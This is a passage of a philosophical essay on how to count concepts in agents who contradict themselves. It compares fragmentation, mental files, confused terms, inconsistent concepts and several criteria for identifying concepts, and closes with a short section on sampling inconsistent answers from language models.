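Fragmentation explains a contradiction by the different circumstances in which each belief guides the agent. *Fragmentation in Mind and in Reality*, the announcement of a 2019 workshop, summarises the view of Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. Someone can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q", because one fragment of her mind contains p but not q and another contains q but not p. Philosophers have used this idea to explain delusions, implicit bias and the beliefs people form when they have too much to think about.

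In a review of the essay collection *The Fragmented Mind*, Aronowitz (2023) gives a simple example. When asked about biology, a person knows that sea cucumbers are animals related to starfish, but when she sees them on a menu, she thinks they are a vegetable. If she were a vegetarian, she might order them.

In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo try to make the idea precise. They argue that to explain what someone does, we have to specify both the information she has and the conditions under which she can use it. For example, a bank manager might dial the right combination with her hand on the safe but be unable to tell it to a colleague over the phone.

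Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a single state of mind by a family of credence functions, each associated with a condition under which the agent makes a choice. A credence function assigns a degree of confidence to every proposition. Let A be "sea cucumbers are animals", and suppose that the diner's confidence is:

P(A) = 0.99 in a biology exam

P(A) = 0.05 in a restaurant

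In each condition, she chooses the option with the highest expected utility under that condition's function. No single value of P(A) would explain both her exam answer and her order. Elga and Rayo also require some coherence within the theory, so that as her attention shifts, further "obvious" logical information becomes available to her.

A theorist could fit any behaviour by positing a new function for each choice, just as an observer can remove almost any contradiction by giving each use of a word a separate meaning. As Aronowitz reports, Egan asks what constraints would stop a theorist from adding fragments until the model merely redescribes what the agent does.

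This account does not require a second concept, because the same concept can occur in beliefs from several fragments, just as the same name can occur in several notebooks.

### A confused term

Joseph Camp's *Confusion* (2002) describes a man, Fred, who thinks his ant colony contains one big ant, which he calls Charley. It actually contains two, and he never notices them together. If he sees one limping in the morning and the other walking normally at noon, he may come to believe both that Charley has a bad leg and that Charley's legs are fine.

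Fred trades on identity whenever he combines what he saw in the morning with what he saw at noon. So by the test he has one concept, like Antoine with his two Pavarottis. Camp denies that Fred's confusion consists in falsely believing that one big ant is the other. To have that belief, Fred would need to think of the two ants separately, and he has never done so.

It is unclear whether "Charley has a bad leg" is true. Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) addresses the same problem for a scientific term, Isaac Newton's "mass". Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass doesn't depend on its speed. Relativity theory has two quantities he might have meant. Proper mass is the same at every speed, while relativistic mass increases with speed.

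A body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Multiplying its velocity by its relativistic mass gives the right momentum, but using its proper mass gives a result that is 20% too low. So relativistic mass fits only Newton's claim about momentum, and proper mass fits only his claim about speed.

Field argues that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both proper mass and relativistic mass. To evaluate a sentence containing the word, we read "mass" as proper mass throughout, and separately as relativistic mass throughout. The sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

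| Sentence | Proper mass | Relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| Mass is the same at every speed | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same at every speed | False | False | False |
| To speed up two bodies in the same way, we need more force for the one with more mass | True | True | True |

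If we treat "Charley" the same way, "Charley is an ant" is true and "Charley has a bad leg" is neither true nor false.

Physicists who learn relativity theory have two concepts of mass where Newton had one. Newton applied everything he knew about mass to the same problems and had no reason to distinguish two quantities. The later distinction lets us sort his claims into two consistent sets, but that isn't evidence that he had already made it.

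### A concept whose own rules conflict

In the examples so far, the conflict comes from a slip, from limited access to information, or from something in the world that the thinker has failed to distinguish. Some philosophers think that a person can also reach a contradiction by using a concept correctly. Deigan (2022), in *Bad Concepts, Bilateral Contents*, explains this with an invented word from Kevin Scharp. "Rable" has two rules:

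1. "Rable" applies to a thing if it is a table.
2. "Rable" disapplies to a thing if it is red.

A brown table is a rable and a red couch is not, so someone could use the word for years without trouble. But when she comes across a red table, the rules require her to say both that it is a rable and that it is not. Unlike Ruth, she hasn't overlooked anything.

Some real words may be like this. "Boche" is an old term of abuse for Germans. On one account, it applies to all Germans but only to barbarous people, so it both applies and does not apply to a German who is not barbarous.

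Scharp and Matti Eklund make a similar claim about truth. We seem entitled to move from any sentence S to "S is true", and from "S is true" to S. Let L be the sentence "L is not true":

1. Suppose that L is true.
2. By the rule that leads from "S is true" to S, L is not true.
3. The supposition has led to its own denial, so L is not true.
4. But "L is not true" is L itself. By the rule that leads from S to "S is true", L is true.

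Eklund holds that people who understand "true" are disposed to accept the principles behind this reasoning, even though the principles can't all be correct. Scharp's *Replacing Truth* (2013) recommends that we replace truth, for some purposes, with two concepts that each keep one of the two rules. This recommendation doesn't imply that people already have two concepts of truth.

*Inferential Role and the Ideal of Deductive Logic* (2018) distinguishes two ways to understand the claim that a language is inconsistent. One is that the facts that give certain words their meanings conflict. The other is that understanding the language involves believing a false theory about what its words mean, so a speaker who learns the language properly acquires a false belief.

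Herman Cappelen concluded that people who reject inferential-role accounts, on which a concept's rules make it the concept it is, can't make sense of inconsistent concepts. Deigan disagrees, and his reply depends on what sort of content a concept has. Suppose the content of "rable" only determines, for each thing, the set of possible worlds in which it is a rable. The actual world either belongs to the set for this red table or does not, so there can be no contradiction.

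Deigan instead gives contents two parts. For "this is a rable", these are the set of possible facts that would make it true and the set that would make it false. The first set can include the table's being a table, and the second its being red. If the table is red, both facts obtain, and the sentence is both true and false. Someone who dislikes talk of facts can use two overlapping sets of possible worlds. Either way, the account doesn't say which inferences a person must accept to have the concept. Those who agree with Williamson that there are no such inferences can therefore still explain the inconsistent pattern by a conflict in the concept itself.

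Deigan admits it is hard to say what is wrong with having such a concept. If "this is a rable" is both true and false, then someone without the concept misses a truth. He is inclined to accept that there are true contradictions of this kind but deny that it is rational to keep the concepts that let us think them. He doesn't claim to have a full defence of this view.

### Fragments and files in Frege's cases

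Frege's cases, in which someone thinks of one thing in two ways without realising that it is one thing, look similar to cases of fragmentation. Aronowitz's example is a person who knows of Václav Havel the politician and Havel the playwright but doesn't realise that they are the same man. She sometimes finds the two kinds of case hard to tell apart. She describes the difference as one of emphasis, since theories of fragmentation focus on differences in what the agent takes to be true, while theories of files focus on differences in how the agent thinks of a thing.

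Fragmentation alone can't explain why Peter keeps his beliefs about the pianist and the statesman apart. If his beliefs about the pianist guide him among music lovers, and his beliefs about the statesman guide him among politicians, that would explain why he doesn't think of the prime minister when he hears about the concert in Paris. But Peter can also think about both at once, and say that the pianist has musical talent while the statesman has none. Two files can explain why he still refuses to combine his beliefs, but limited access can't, because all the relevant beliefs are then available to him in one situation.

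The man with conflicting opinions of his brother seems to be in the opposite position to Peter. He treats everything he knows about his brother as being about one man, but he can't always bring it all to mind. A file contains what a thinker treats as being about one thing, while a fragment contains what she can use together in a given situation. So Peter can have two files in one fragment, and the man can have one file whose contents are spread across different fragments.

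Michael Murez defends a similar division of labour in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, where he argues that fragments and files have distinct but complementary roles in explaining what people do. He proposes a model of belief that includes both. He also thinks that both notions risk either explaining very little or conflicting with the empirical evidence. If "she has two fragments" just means that she behaves inconsistently, it doesn't explain why she does, but if it means that her brain has two separate stores of information, psychologists might discover that this is false.

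Some examples fit either account until we learn more. The diner may know that the sea cucumbers on menus are the creatures she studied but not think of it in restaurants, or she may never have connected the two. If she would be surprised to learn that they are the same, she probably has two concepts.

### Different facts or two descriptions?

Whether fragments and files are different facts about a thinker depends partly on what fragments are. Aronowitz finds two answers in the literature. Dispositionalists hold that to have several fragments is just to be disposed to act in a pattern best explained by more than one set of beliefs. Representationalists regard fragments as real parts of the mind. The representationalists Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum propose that new environments open new fragments. Someone who learns about pastries in a Portuguese class may store this information separately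 from what she already knows about pastries, even if it conflicts with none of her other beliefs. For a dispositionalist this is impossible, because she has a second fragment only if there is a conflict in what she does.

Schwarz explains in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* that if we attribute beliefs by interpreting behaviour, separate storage is not enough for fragmentation, because the division has to affect what the person does. The best explanation of her actions must include the belief that p in some contexts and leave it out in others. Clarke, by contrast, identifies files with whatever causes a thinker to combine certain beliefs. If we think of both files and fragments as causes, a thinker can have one kind of division without the other, so the two kinds are distinct.

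Even a dispositionalist can distinguish Peter from the man with the brother, because they are disposed to do different things when they consider both beliefs together. But a theorist determined to use only one of the notions can usually adjust it to fit. In *Indexicality, Transparency, and Mental Files*, Ball shows how this happens in a dispute about two kinds of file.

Ball imagines a computer that records the weather. At every tick it creates a new numbered file, and it always puts information about the present in the file with the highest number. We can describe each file as a permanent file for one moment, which the computer first uses while that moment is present. We can also describe it as a "now" file that turns into a permanent file at the next tick. The computer does the same thing on both descriptions. Ball tries to distinguish the two descriptions with a case in which someone puts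 information about three birds into one file, but finds that each can be adjusted to give the same results as the other. He doubts there could be evidence that human files are of one kind rather than the other.

The dispute between fragments and files could develop in the same way. One could explain Peter without files by saying that he has fragments that stay separate even while he compares their contents. One could also avoid using fragments to explain the man with the brother, by saying that he has two files, which he merges when reminded and separates again later. Both proposals fit the behaviour only by giving up what made the two notions useful. It seems better to keep both notions and look for interventions that affect fragments and files differently.

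### Three interventions

Suppose that an agent has failed to combine two beliefs, or has accepted a contradiction. We can tell it that the two beliefs are about the same thing. We can remind it of both beliefs without suggesting whether they are about the same thing. Or we can point out the contradiction. If the agent pays attention and believes what we tell it, the five explanations predict roughly the following:

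| Explanation | Supplying the identity premise | Reminding the agent of both beliefs | Pointing out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts (Peter) | He learns something new, draws the missing conclusions and gives up a conflicting belief | He still refuses to combine the beliefs | He denies that there is one and says that he means two men |
| One concept, contradictory beliefs (Ruth) | She already knew it, so it helps only as a reminder | She may do the sum and see the conflict | She admits it and changes her mind |
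| One concept, fragmented mind (the diner, if she knows what is on the menu) | She already knew it, so it helps only as a reminder | She combines the beliefs, at least for now | She admits it, but may make the same mistake at her next meal |
| Confused term (Fred) | He already assumes it, although it is false | He combines the beliefs and may notice the conflict | He admits it and may reject an observation, decide that Charley has recovered, or suspect that there are two ants |
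| Conflicting rules (a user of "rable") | She already takes both rules to govern one word, so she learns nothing | She may derive the contradiction for the first time | She admits it, but can't remove it without changing how she uses the word |

The two-concept explanation is the only one that predicts the identity premise will help when the reminder doesn't. We need the reminder as a control because nobody can supply the identity premise without reminding the agent of the beliefs it connects. If we tell the man that the brother he called trustworthy on Monday is the one he called untrustworthy on Thursday, we remind him of both opinions. He may then resolve the conflict because of the reminder, rather than because he has learned that both opinions are about the same person.

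For example, two agents might each combine 20% of the pairs of beliefs we test, and 90% after we supply the identity premise. On this evidence alone, both seem to have lacked the premise. But in the control, where we give each agent only a reminder, one might combine 88% of the pairs and the other 21%. The reminder alone would then account for nearly all of the first agent's improvement. It would barely help the second, as we would expect if that agent had two concepts. We have to give the reminder before the identity premise, or use separate groups of similar agents, because an agent that has learned the premise can't easily put it aside.

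Writing a reminder that carries no information about identity is harder than it looks. Aronowitz discusses Egan's example about the youngest of the von Trapp children. Someone can answer yes or no when asked whether her name was Gretl, but can't produce the name when the question leaves it out. Egan says that the two answers require exactly the same information. Aronowitz replies that the yes-or-no question supplies a name, so a person could answer it knowing less, perhaps just the first letter. She also objects that Elga and Rayo's approach treats a question that conveys information the same way as a purely physical condition, such as spinning in a circle, that happens to help someone remember.

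Her objection matters for the control, because "You also said that Paderewski is prime minister" may suggest to Peter that we are still talking about the pianist. It would be safer to repeat each sentence and say where he accepted it, without words like "also", "he" or "the same". The reminder should also be about as long and as prominent as the identity premise. Otherwise, the identity premise might work better only because it is a better reminder.

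### Where the predictions coincide

The table doesn't distinguish Ruth from the diner very well, because both already know the identity and may correct themselves after a reminder. To tell contradictory beliefs from fragmentation, we have to check whether the agent's mistakes depend on the situation and return when the situation does. An agent that makes the same mistake in every restaurant and never in an exam is probably fragmented, but repeating a mistake once could be an ordinary lapse.

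Reminders don't always bring fragments together, either. Aronowitz cites Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine had come to believe that God is immaterial but still felt forced to imagine God as taking up space. He noticed the conflict and tried to get rid of the images, but they returned at once. Aronowitz observes that this differs from the usual examples of fragmentation, since the division persists although Augustine is aware of it. Whether a reminder helps therefore doesn't distinguish Augustine from Peter. But unlike Peter, Augustine wouldn't be helped by an identity premise, and he never explains the conflict by saying that he has two gods in mind.

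Fred's case is harder, because the difference between a confused term and ordinary contradictory beliefs may lie entirely outside the agent. Suppose the colony had only one big ant, which limped in the morning and had recovered by noon. Fred could have had the same experiences, formed the same beliefs and given the same answers to every question, so we have to look in the colony to find out whether "Charley" is a confused term.

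Conflicting rules are hard to identify because a rule is hard to distinguish from a belief. A person who calls all Germans "Boche" and infers that they are barbarous may have a concept with inconsistent rules. Or she may have a word that simply refers to Germans and a false, insulting belief about them. She could draw the same inferences and resist correction just as stubbornly either way. To choose between these explanations, we need to know which of her inferences belong to the concept, and Quine's attack on the analytic-synthetic distinction makes that hard to settle.

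### Is there always a definite number?

Pointing out a contradiction can also change how many concepts an agent has. In an example that Ball bases on a true story, someone accepts two sentences:

1. Barry Smith is a philosopher of mind and language who works in London.
2. Barry Smith is an ontologist who works in Buffalo.

He concludes that some philosopher of mind and language works in Buffalo, and supposes that the man divides his time between two universities. Then he decides that no one could have distinguished himself in both fields in this way, so there must be two Barry Smiths. He now adds two more sentences, with the London man in mind for the first and the Buffalo man in mind for the second:

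3. Barry Smith is not an ontologist.
4. Barry Smith does not work in London.

He combines sentence 1 with sentence 3, and sentence 2 with sentence 4. Earlier he combined sentence 1 with sentence 2. If all these inferences count, they connect the four sentences in a chain, and we should say he has one concept. But he would now refuse to combine sentence 3 with sentence 4.

Ball uses the example against Recanati's claim that we can't be wrong when two uses of a name seem obviously to mean the same. A simple reply, when counting concepts, is that Goodsell's criterion applies only to beliefs held at the same time, so the person in the example had one concept before he changed his mind and has two now. An observer who finds two concepts after pointing out a conflict therefore can't assume that there were two before.

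But the change may be gradual. Ball describes it as a file that branches, and notes that the thinker has to work out which man each piece of information came from. He may remember that Barry Smith won a prize but not know which Barry Smith it was. While he is sorting his beliefs, there may be no definite number of concepts, just as there may be no definite number of heaps while someone is dividing a pile of sand.

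Philosophers disagree about whether the number can also be indefinite for an agent that isn't changing its mind. A representationalist about fragments thinks that a person has a definite number of them, regardless of which number best suits the observer's model. For a dispositionalist, the number depends on what best explains the person's behaviour. If one concept in two fragments and two concepts in one fragment explained everything an agent would do equally well, a dispositionalist about both concepts and fragments could conclude that there was nothing more to find out. Clarke could not conclude this from the behaviour alone, because on his view the causes of the agent's inferences might still differ. He would have to say that we don't yet know how many files the agent has.

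## Identifying concepts by symbol, origin or reference

When an agent's behaviour doesn't settle how many concepts it has, something other than its inferences might. Philosophers have proposed identifying a concept by the mental symbol that carries it, its history, its referent, or the way a thinker keeps track of a topic. These criteria don't depend directly on which conclusions the agent draws, so they may give an answer for the man who contradicts himself about his brother as well as for Peter.

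### Two mental symbols for one man

Jerry Fodor argued that people think in a language of thought, an inner system of symbols that combine by rules, much as words combine into sentences. In *Rethinking the language of thought*, Schneider and Katz (2011) explain that mental operations respond to the form of these symbols, not their meaning. For example, one operation might turn anything of the form "Q and R" into "Q", whatever Q and R are about.

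Fodor was an atomist. On his view, as Stainton and Viger (2000) report in *Review of Concepts*, having one concept never requires having any other. Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, represents a concept of Fodor's kind as a pair:

⟨referent, mental symbol⟩

If a concept consists of a symbol and what it refers to, two concepts differ when either the symbol or the reference differs. Someone who takes Hesperus and Phosphorus for two heavenly bodies has two concepts of the same planet, each with a different symbol.

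In *LOT 2* (2008), according to *When Fodor Met Frege* (2015), Fodor argued that the language of thought also solves Kripke's puzzle about Paderewski. A theorist who counts mental symbols can give Peter two that correspond to the same spoken name:

⟨Paderewski, PADEREWSKI-1⟩

⟨Paderewski, PADEREWSKI-2⟩

Peter then has two concepts of one man, and the spoken name hides the difference between them.

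Fodor found it hard to see how two mental representations could have different effects unless they differed in form. If he was right, Peter's two groups of uses must involve different symbols, because they lead him to different conclusions. But a single representation can have different effects depending on whether a person believes it or merely wants it to be true. Fragmentation can also make one representation have different effects in different situations. So we can't infer a second symbol from different effects alone.

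### What makes two occurrences the same symbol?

Wezenberg (2014), in *The Content and Nature of Thought*, calls this the type-identity problem and regards it as a major obstacle to the language of thought hypothesis. We can usually recognise a printed word by its shape, but nobody has found writing in the brain that we could recognise in the same way.

Stojnić and Lepore (2020), in *Fodor and demonstratives in LOT*, discuss a version of the problem that they once put to Fodor. Someone looks through two tubes, one for each eye, and sees a red dot on a white surface through each. There is only one dot, but she can't tell, and she wonders whether that is that. Fodor suggested numbering the symbols, so that she wonders whether THAT-1 is THAT-2. Stojnić and Lepore ask what determines each occurrence's number. It can't be the referent, since both occurrences refer to the same dot. The same question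 arises for PADEREWSKI-1 and PADEREWSKI-2. If we assign the numbers by which beliefs Peter combines, we are only recording the result of the earlier test.

Aydede argues that Fodor has no good way to say when symbols in different people's heads are the same. Physical likeness can't make them the same, since it is implausible that every brain realises the symbol for dogs in the same way, and Fodor himself rejected this. Having the same function could, but a symbol's function consists largely of its relations to other symbols. Fodor's theory would then make concepts as hard to share as they are on the holistic theories he rejected.

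Fodor could reply that people need to share only the first member of the pair, the referent. Psychological laws would then refer to what people think about and not to the symbols they use. Someone like Oedipus, who didn't know that Jocasta was his mother, would be an exception. Aydede answers that ordinary explanations depend on more than the referent. People in danger run towards a place if they believe Superman is there, but not if they believe only that Clark Kent is. This holds for many people, so it is hard to treat them all as exceptions.

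We can set this dispute aside when we count one person's concepts, because Peter doesn't have to share his symbols with anyone. Physical form might then be enough to tell his concepts apart, but we would still have to know which physical differences matter. Two copies of the letter "a" can differ in ink and font, and two occurrences of one symbol in Peter's brain may also differ in ways that don't affect his thinking. We would probably have to look at what the symbols do to find out which differences matter.

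### Schneider's computational roles

Susan Schneider holds that a symbol's total role in the algorithms the mind runs determines its type. *On Individuating LOT Symbols* describes her method, which starts from the laws of cognitive science and replaces the name of each symbol with a variable. A symbol is then whatever occupies a certain position in the resulting pattern. Schneider thinks the role has to be total because otherwise psychological explanations would be incomplete or their generalisations would have counterexamples.

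Schneider and Katz say that this role includes a symbol's role in inference and classification, as well as such things as how quickly a person recognises an object in a picture. Peter's two symbols differ in total role, so he has two concepts. But the criterion now depends partly on inference again, so the problem of an inconsistent agent's mistakes may return.

A reviewer of her book *The Language of Thought* objects that a symbol for negation can't depend on everything a person does with it in a theory that may be inconsistent. The reviewer compares the symbol to a bishop in chess, which is defined by the small set of moves the rules allow it, not by everything players do with it, including illegal moves. If the symbol depended on all its uses, a person's mistakes would become part of it, as they do with inferential role, and psychologists could not study them as mistakes.

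Schneider replies to the charge that no two people could share her symbols by saying that the symbols only have to match within one person. But the reviewer points out that total roles, like Anna's role for "Tom", also change as one person learns more.

Two simple computer programs show how much of this problem a defender of symbols can avoid. The first checks each new sentence against the last ten it stored. On Monday it stores "B is trustworthy". On Thursday, after storing fifty other sentences, it adds "B is not trustworthy" and detects no conflict. The second checks each new sentence against everything it has stored, but it uses "B1" in Monday's sentence and "B2" in Thursday's, so it detects no conflict either. Their output is the same here, but a programmer who reads the code can see that the first has one symbol and a short search, while the second has two symbols.

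The two occurrences of "B" belong to one symbol because the first program would match them if it ever compared them. This matching operation plays the same role in the program as trading on identity does in a thinker, and it works the same way whether or not the program finds the contradiction. So the symbol criterion can give a definite answer for an inconsistent agent, but it relies on only one part of the symbol's role. If we count everything that happens to each occurrence, Monday's "B" and Thursday's "B" differ, because only Thursday's is still within the last ten sentences.

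This answer also requires that the agent have discrete symbols. Connectionist networks compute with many simple connected units. They spread a representation over many units and don't build complex representations by placing symbols side by side. Schneider and Katz reply that such a network may still implement symbols at a higher level of description. Whether a particular network does so is an empirical question.

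### Kaplan on the identity of words

David Kaplan identified words, rather than concepts, by their history and the intentions of the people who use them. In *Words* (1990), he imagines a game in which one player says a name and the other earns money by repeating it. Kaplan thinks the second player succeeds as long as she sincerely intends to repeat the name, even if she mumbles or has a strong accent. Sound and spelling don't determine which word someone has used. "Colour" and "color" are the same word. The "Donald" that names Donald Trump is a different word from the "Donald" that names the philosopher Donald Davidson, because people introduced the two names and passed them on separately.

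Kaplan wrote in 2011 that Peter had made a "linguistic error" and so didn't meet the conditions for disquotation, but he didn't explain how this followed from his theory. Tarnowski and Głowacki, in *Words on Kripke's Puzzle*, agree with earlier critics that Kaplan can't explain it by saying that Peter uses two names. A speaker can use an existing name just by intending to, but Peter doesn't create a second name merely by thinking there is one. In both circles he learns the name from people who are talking about the same man, and he intends to repeat what he heard, so by Kaplan's own criterion he uses one word.

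Tarnowski and Głowacki use an example to repair the solution. Two Japanese students at an American university can't hear the difference between "r" and "l". Both work as lectors, and the head of the university is the rector. Akira learns that "lector" and "rector" are two words. Botan thinks they are one word with two meanings. If Akira says "I am a rector", he has used the word "lector" and mispronounced it. If Botan says "I am a lector", he gets the pronunciation right only by luck, and the ambiguous word he means to use doesn't exist in English.

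Tarnowski and Głowacki call a use of a word conservative if the speaker's mental representation of the word corresponds to exactly one word of the public language, and that word to exactly one of the speaker's representations. They restrict the disquotational principle to conservative uses. Botan has one representation for two public words. Peter makes the reverse mistake, with two representations for one public name, so his uses of "Paderewski" aren't conservative. His assent therefore doesn't entitle us to report that he believes Paderewski had musical talent, or that he believes Paderewski had none, so we can't derive a contradiction.

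This restriction seems to rule out too many reports. If Peter says among music lovers that Paderewski is playing in Paris on Friday, everyone there would report that he believes it, but the principle no longer supports that report. Tarnowski and Głowacki allow that there are other ways to find out what Botan is trying to say, and they could say the same about Peter. The reports would then be legitimate but would need a different justification.

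With this repair, counting concepts again depends on mental symbols. The name's public history makes it one word, and we get two only by counting Peter's representations of it. The man with the brother, by contrast, uses one phrase, represents it as one phrase, and intends the same phrase on Monday and Thursday. His contradictory opinions don't change this. An observer can't see his intentions directly, and Herman Cappelen objected to Kaplan that if intentions determined which word someone had used, hearers could never know which word it was. Tarnowski and Głowacki answer that how we recognise a word is a separate question from what makes it that word. A word's sound can be good evidence of the speaker's intention even if the sound doesn't determine the word.

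### Concepts with a history

In *Seven Puzzles of Thought and How to Solve Them* (2012), Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye apply the idea of a shared history to concepts themselves. They hold that a simple concept begins with an originating use, and that later uses belong to the same concept because they derive from that one. HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS have separate origins, so they are two concepts of one planet. Burge's patient and his doctor can share the concept of arthritis despite their different inferences, because both acquired it from the same tradition.

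Peter has one concept by this criterion, because his uses of the name in both circles go back, through the people who taught it to him, to its introduction as a name for Paderewski. He therefore has contradictory beliefs, and an originalist has to accept that Peter can't tell by reflection that they contain the same concept.

The number of concepts then can't explain why Peter refuses to combine his beliefs, so an originalist has to appeal to something else, such as how Peter stores information. This position is consistent, but anyone who wants to know how Peter's thinking is organised will still have to count something other than concepts in the originalist's sense.

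Mistakes in passing on a concept cause a further difficulty. In an example from Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo wrongly took it for the name of the island. Present uses descend from the older ones but refer to the island. An originalist can say that Marco Polo started a new concept without realising it. She must then explain why Peter didn't also start one when he concluded that there was a second Paderewski. She could plausibly answer that Marco Polo's mistake changed what the name referred to, whereas Peter's uses still referred to the same man, but this answer relies on reference as well as origin.

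### One referent and two guises

Millians such as Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames hold that a name contributes only its referent to what a sentence expresses. Peter always uses "Paderewski" for the same man, so on this view "Paderewski had musical talent" expresses the same proposition whenever he says it, and he believes both that proposition and its negation.

Salmon explains Peter's rationality with guises, the ways in which a thinker can grasp a proposition. In *Frege's Puzzle* (1986), he analyses belief by means of a relation, BEL, between a person, a proposition and a guise:

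A believes p if and only if there is a guise x such that A grasps p by means of x and BEL(A, p, x).

Peter accepts the proposition that Paderewski had musical talent when he grasps it under a guise connected with the pianist. He accepts its negation under a guise connected with the statesman. He can't discover by logic alone that the two propositions conflict.

The analysis also applies to the more cautious Peter, who has no opinion about the statesman's musical gifts. He believes the proposition because he accepts it under the pianist guise, and one guise is enough for belief. He also grasps it under another guise without accepting it. Salmon calls this withholding belief, and a person can withhold belief from a proposition that he also believes. The reporter no longer has to say both that Peter believes it and that he doesn't. Kripke's stronger principle fails because a speaker who doesn't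 assent may still accept the proposition under another guise.

But guises now explain much of what concepts were supposed to explain, including why Peter isn't surprised by his contradictory statements and why he would learn something from hearing that the two men are one. Guises can't correspond to words, since Peter has only one name, or to descriptions, since a person can associate the same description with two supposed men. So we still need to know when two uses involve the same guise. A Millian can reply that guises are not part of the content of beliefs or belief reports. The Millian does disagree with Frege about the content of belief, but this reply gives us no way to count guises.

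In *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, Rupert defends a solution he calls quasi-syntactic. He holds that two ways of thinking about one object differ in their cognitive vehicles, the internal items that carry the thoughts, and that the impression that their contents must differ too is an illusion. If guises are vehicles of this sort, counting guises means counting mental symbols.

Counting concepts by their referents is simpler, provided the term has a referent. *Let's Talk About Paderewski*, an article on the book *Talking About*, describes an argument that confusion about identity can make reference fail. If that argument is right, a criterion based on reference may not determine how many concepts some confused agents have.

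### Keeping track of a topic

Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, start from how things seem to the thinker. In their example, someone sees a photograph of Emmanuel Macron in his office. She thinks that he is the youngest French head of state since Napoleon, wonders which of them is shorter, and notices a novel on his desk. It never occurs to her to ask whether these thoughts about Macron concern one man. It seems obvious to her that they do, and no evidence could make it more certain. Schroeter and Schroeter call this the appearance of de jure sameness. If she instead suspected that a childhood acquaintance called Emmanuel was Macron, she might become certain of it, but it would still be something she had found out.

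On their account, two uses express the same concept of a person if they meet three conditions:

1. A chain of such appearances connects them. The chain can run through memory, and through conversation with other people.
2. The ways in which the thinkers understand the uses don't differ so much that no single interpretation could fit both.
3. The uses have the same referent.

No particular belief or inference is necessary for having the concept of Macron. Someone can have it and still doubt that he is president, or even that he is a human being.

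Peter's pianist uses of "Paderewski" and his statesman uses both meet all three conditions in relation to the public use, so both should express the public concept. But the two groups of uses don't seem to Peter to be about one man, and Schroeter and Schroeter hold that they must therefore express different concepts. Sameness of concept would then not be transitive. They call this a compelling objection and say that the account needs a further condition to rule out mistaken splitting, but they don't formulate one. They conclude that Peter has two concepts and isn't fully competent with the public one, because he doesn't realise that what he learns about the pianist bears on what he learns about the statesman.

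They also discuss a story very like Antoine's, in which a man is moved to Twin Earth without knowing it, and disagree with Goodsell about it. They think the man has two concepts of Pavarotti, although he treats all his information as about one singer. His memory of the lake was true and well supported when he formed it. If it came to be about the second Pavarotti, it would become false and lose its support. They prefer to say that the memory is still about the first Pavarotti and that the man equivocates through no fault of his own. They think concepts set a standard for how a thinker should organise her beliefs, which she can fail to meet. They accept that a psychologist who wants to explain someone's reasoning may do better to count files.

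One problem is that such a concept can change even though there is no particular day on which it changes. Each day's use of "Pavarotti" seems to refer to the same man as the previous day's, but after ten years on Twin Earth the referent is different. Schroeter and Schroeter compare their account to the ideal gas laws, which describe real patterns even though they falsely treat molecules as points that don't interact. Similarly, a few uses that belong to neither concept don't show that there are no concepts.

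### Answers for an inconsistent agent

The table applies each criterion to Peter and to the man with the brother.

| Criterion | Peter | The man with the brother | What an observer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental symbol (Fodor) | Two concepts | One, if the same symbol occurs in both opinions | Which occurrences are of the same symbol |
| Total computational role (Schneider) | Two concepts | Unclear, because his lapses may count as part of the role | The algorithms his mind runs |
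| Word (Kaplan, with the repair) | One public name, with two mental representations | One phrase, with one representation | Which word he intends to use |
| Origin (Sainsbury and Tye) | One concept | One concept | Where his uses came from |
| Reference (Salmon and Soames) | One referent, with two guises | One referent, with an unsettled number of guises | What his uses refer to |
| Tracking a topic (Schroeter and Schroeter) | Two concepts | One, if both opinions seem to him to be about one brother | How things seem to him as he thinks |

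Origin and reference give the firmest answers for an inconsistent agent, because neither depends on how well the agent reasons. Even if the man combined his beliefs at random, all his uses of "my brother" could have the same source and refer to the same person. But these criteria give Peter the same number of concepts whether he thinks there are two men or contradicts himself about one. Telling these cases apart was the main reason for asking how many concepts he has.

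Symbols and the tracking of a topic do separate the two cases. But to apply the symbol criterion to an agent whose behaviour is unreliable, we need to know something about its internal workings, and to apply the tracking criterion, we need to know how things seem to the agent. Asking the agent is an imperfect way to find out how things seem to it. Schroeter and Schroeter note that once a thinker steps back and asks whether two thoughts were about the same person, it no longer seems beyond doubt that they were. An observer would do better to watch the agent think about its topic without raising the question, but she could then observe mostly which beliefs it combines.

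## What language models' inconsistent answers show

We can ask a language model the same question a thousand times without its earlier answers affecting later ones, because each conversation can start without any trace of the others. If we questioned Peter about Paderewski that many times, we would expect his earlier answers to affect his later ones. Researchers have asked models many sets of related questions and have often found the answers inconsistent. Few of them were trying to count concepts, so we have to work out which explanation each result favours.

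### Why we have to sample the answers

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next in a text. A chatbot answers a question by picking one of these at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less probable ones. Unless the temperature is zero, the same question can get different answers.

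Suppose we tell a model that Tom bakes bread and is moving to Leeds, then ask whether a baker is moving to Leeds. If it answers "yes" in 70% of conversations, we can't simply say that it draws the inference or that it doesn't. We have to ask many times to estimate the percentage, and our estimate holds only for the wording and language we used.

It also holds only for the character we asked the model to play. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a 2026 study of psychology experiments on language models, gives an extreme example. In one experiment, a scripted partner either did the model an unrequested favour or did not, and then made a demanding request. Models playing a very agreeable character always complied, and models playing a disagreeable one almost never did, whether or not they had received the favour.

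A concept's inferential role in a language model is a pattern in how often the model draws each inference, rather than a pattern of inferences as it is in a person. These frequencies can change with the wording of the prompt, the language it is written in and the character the model is playing.

### Whose inferences are we counting?

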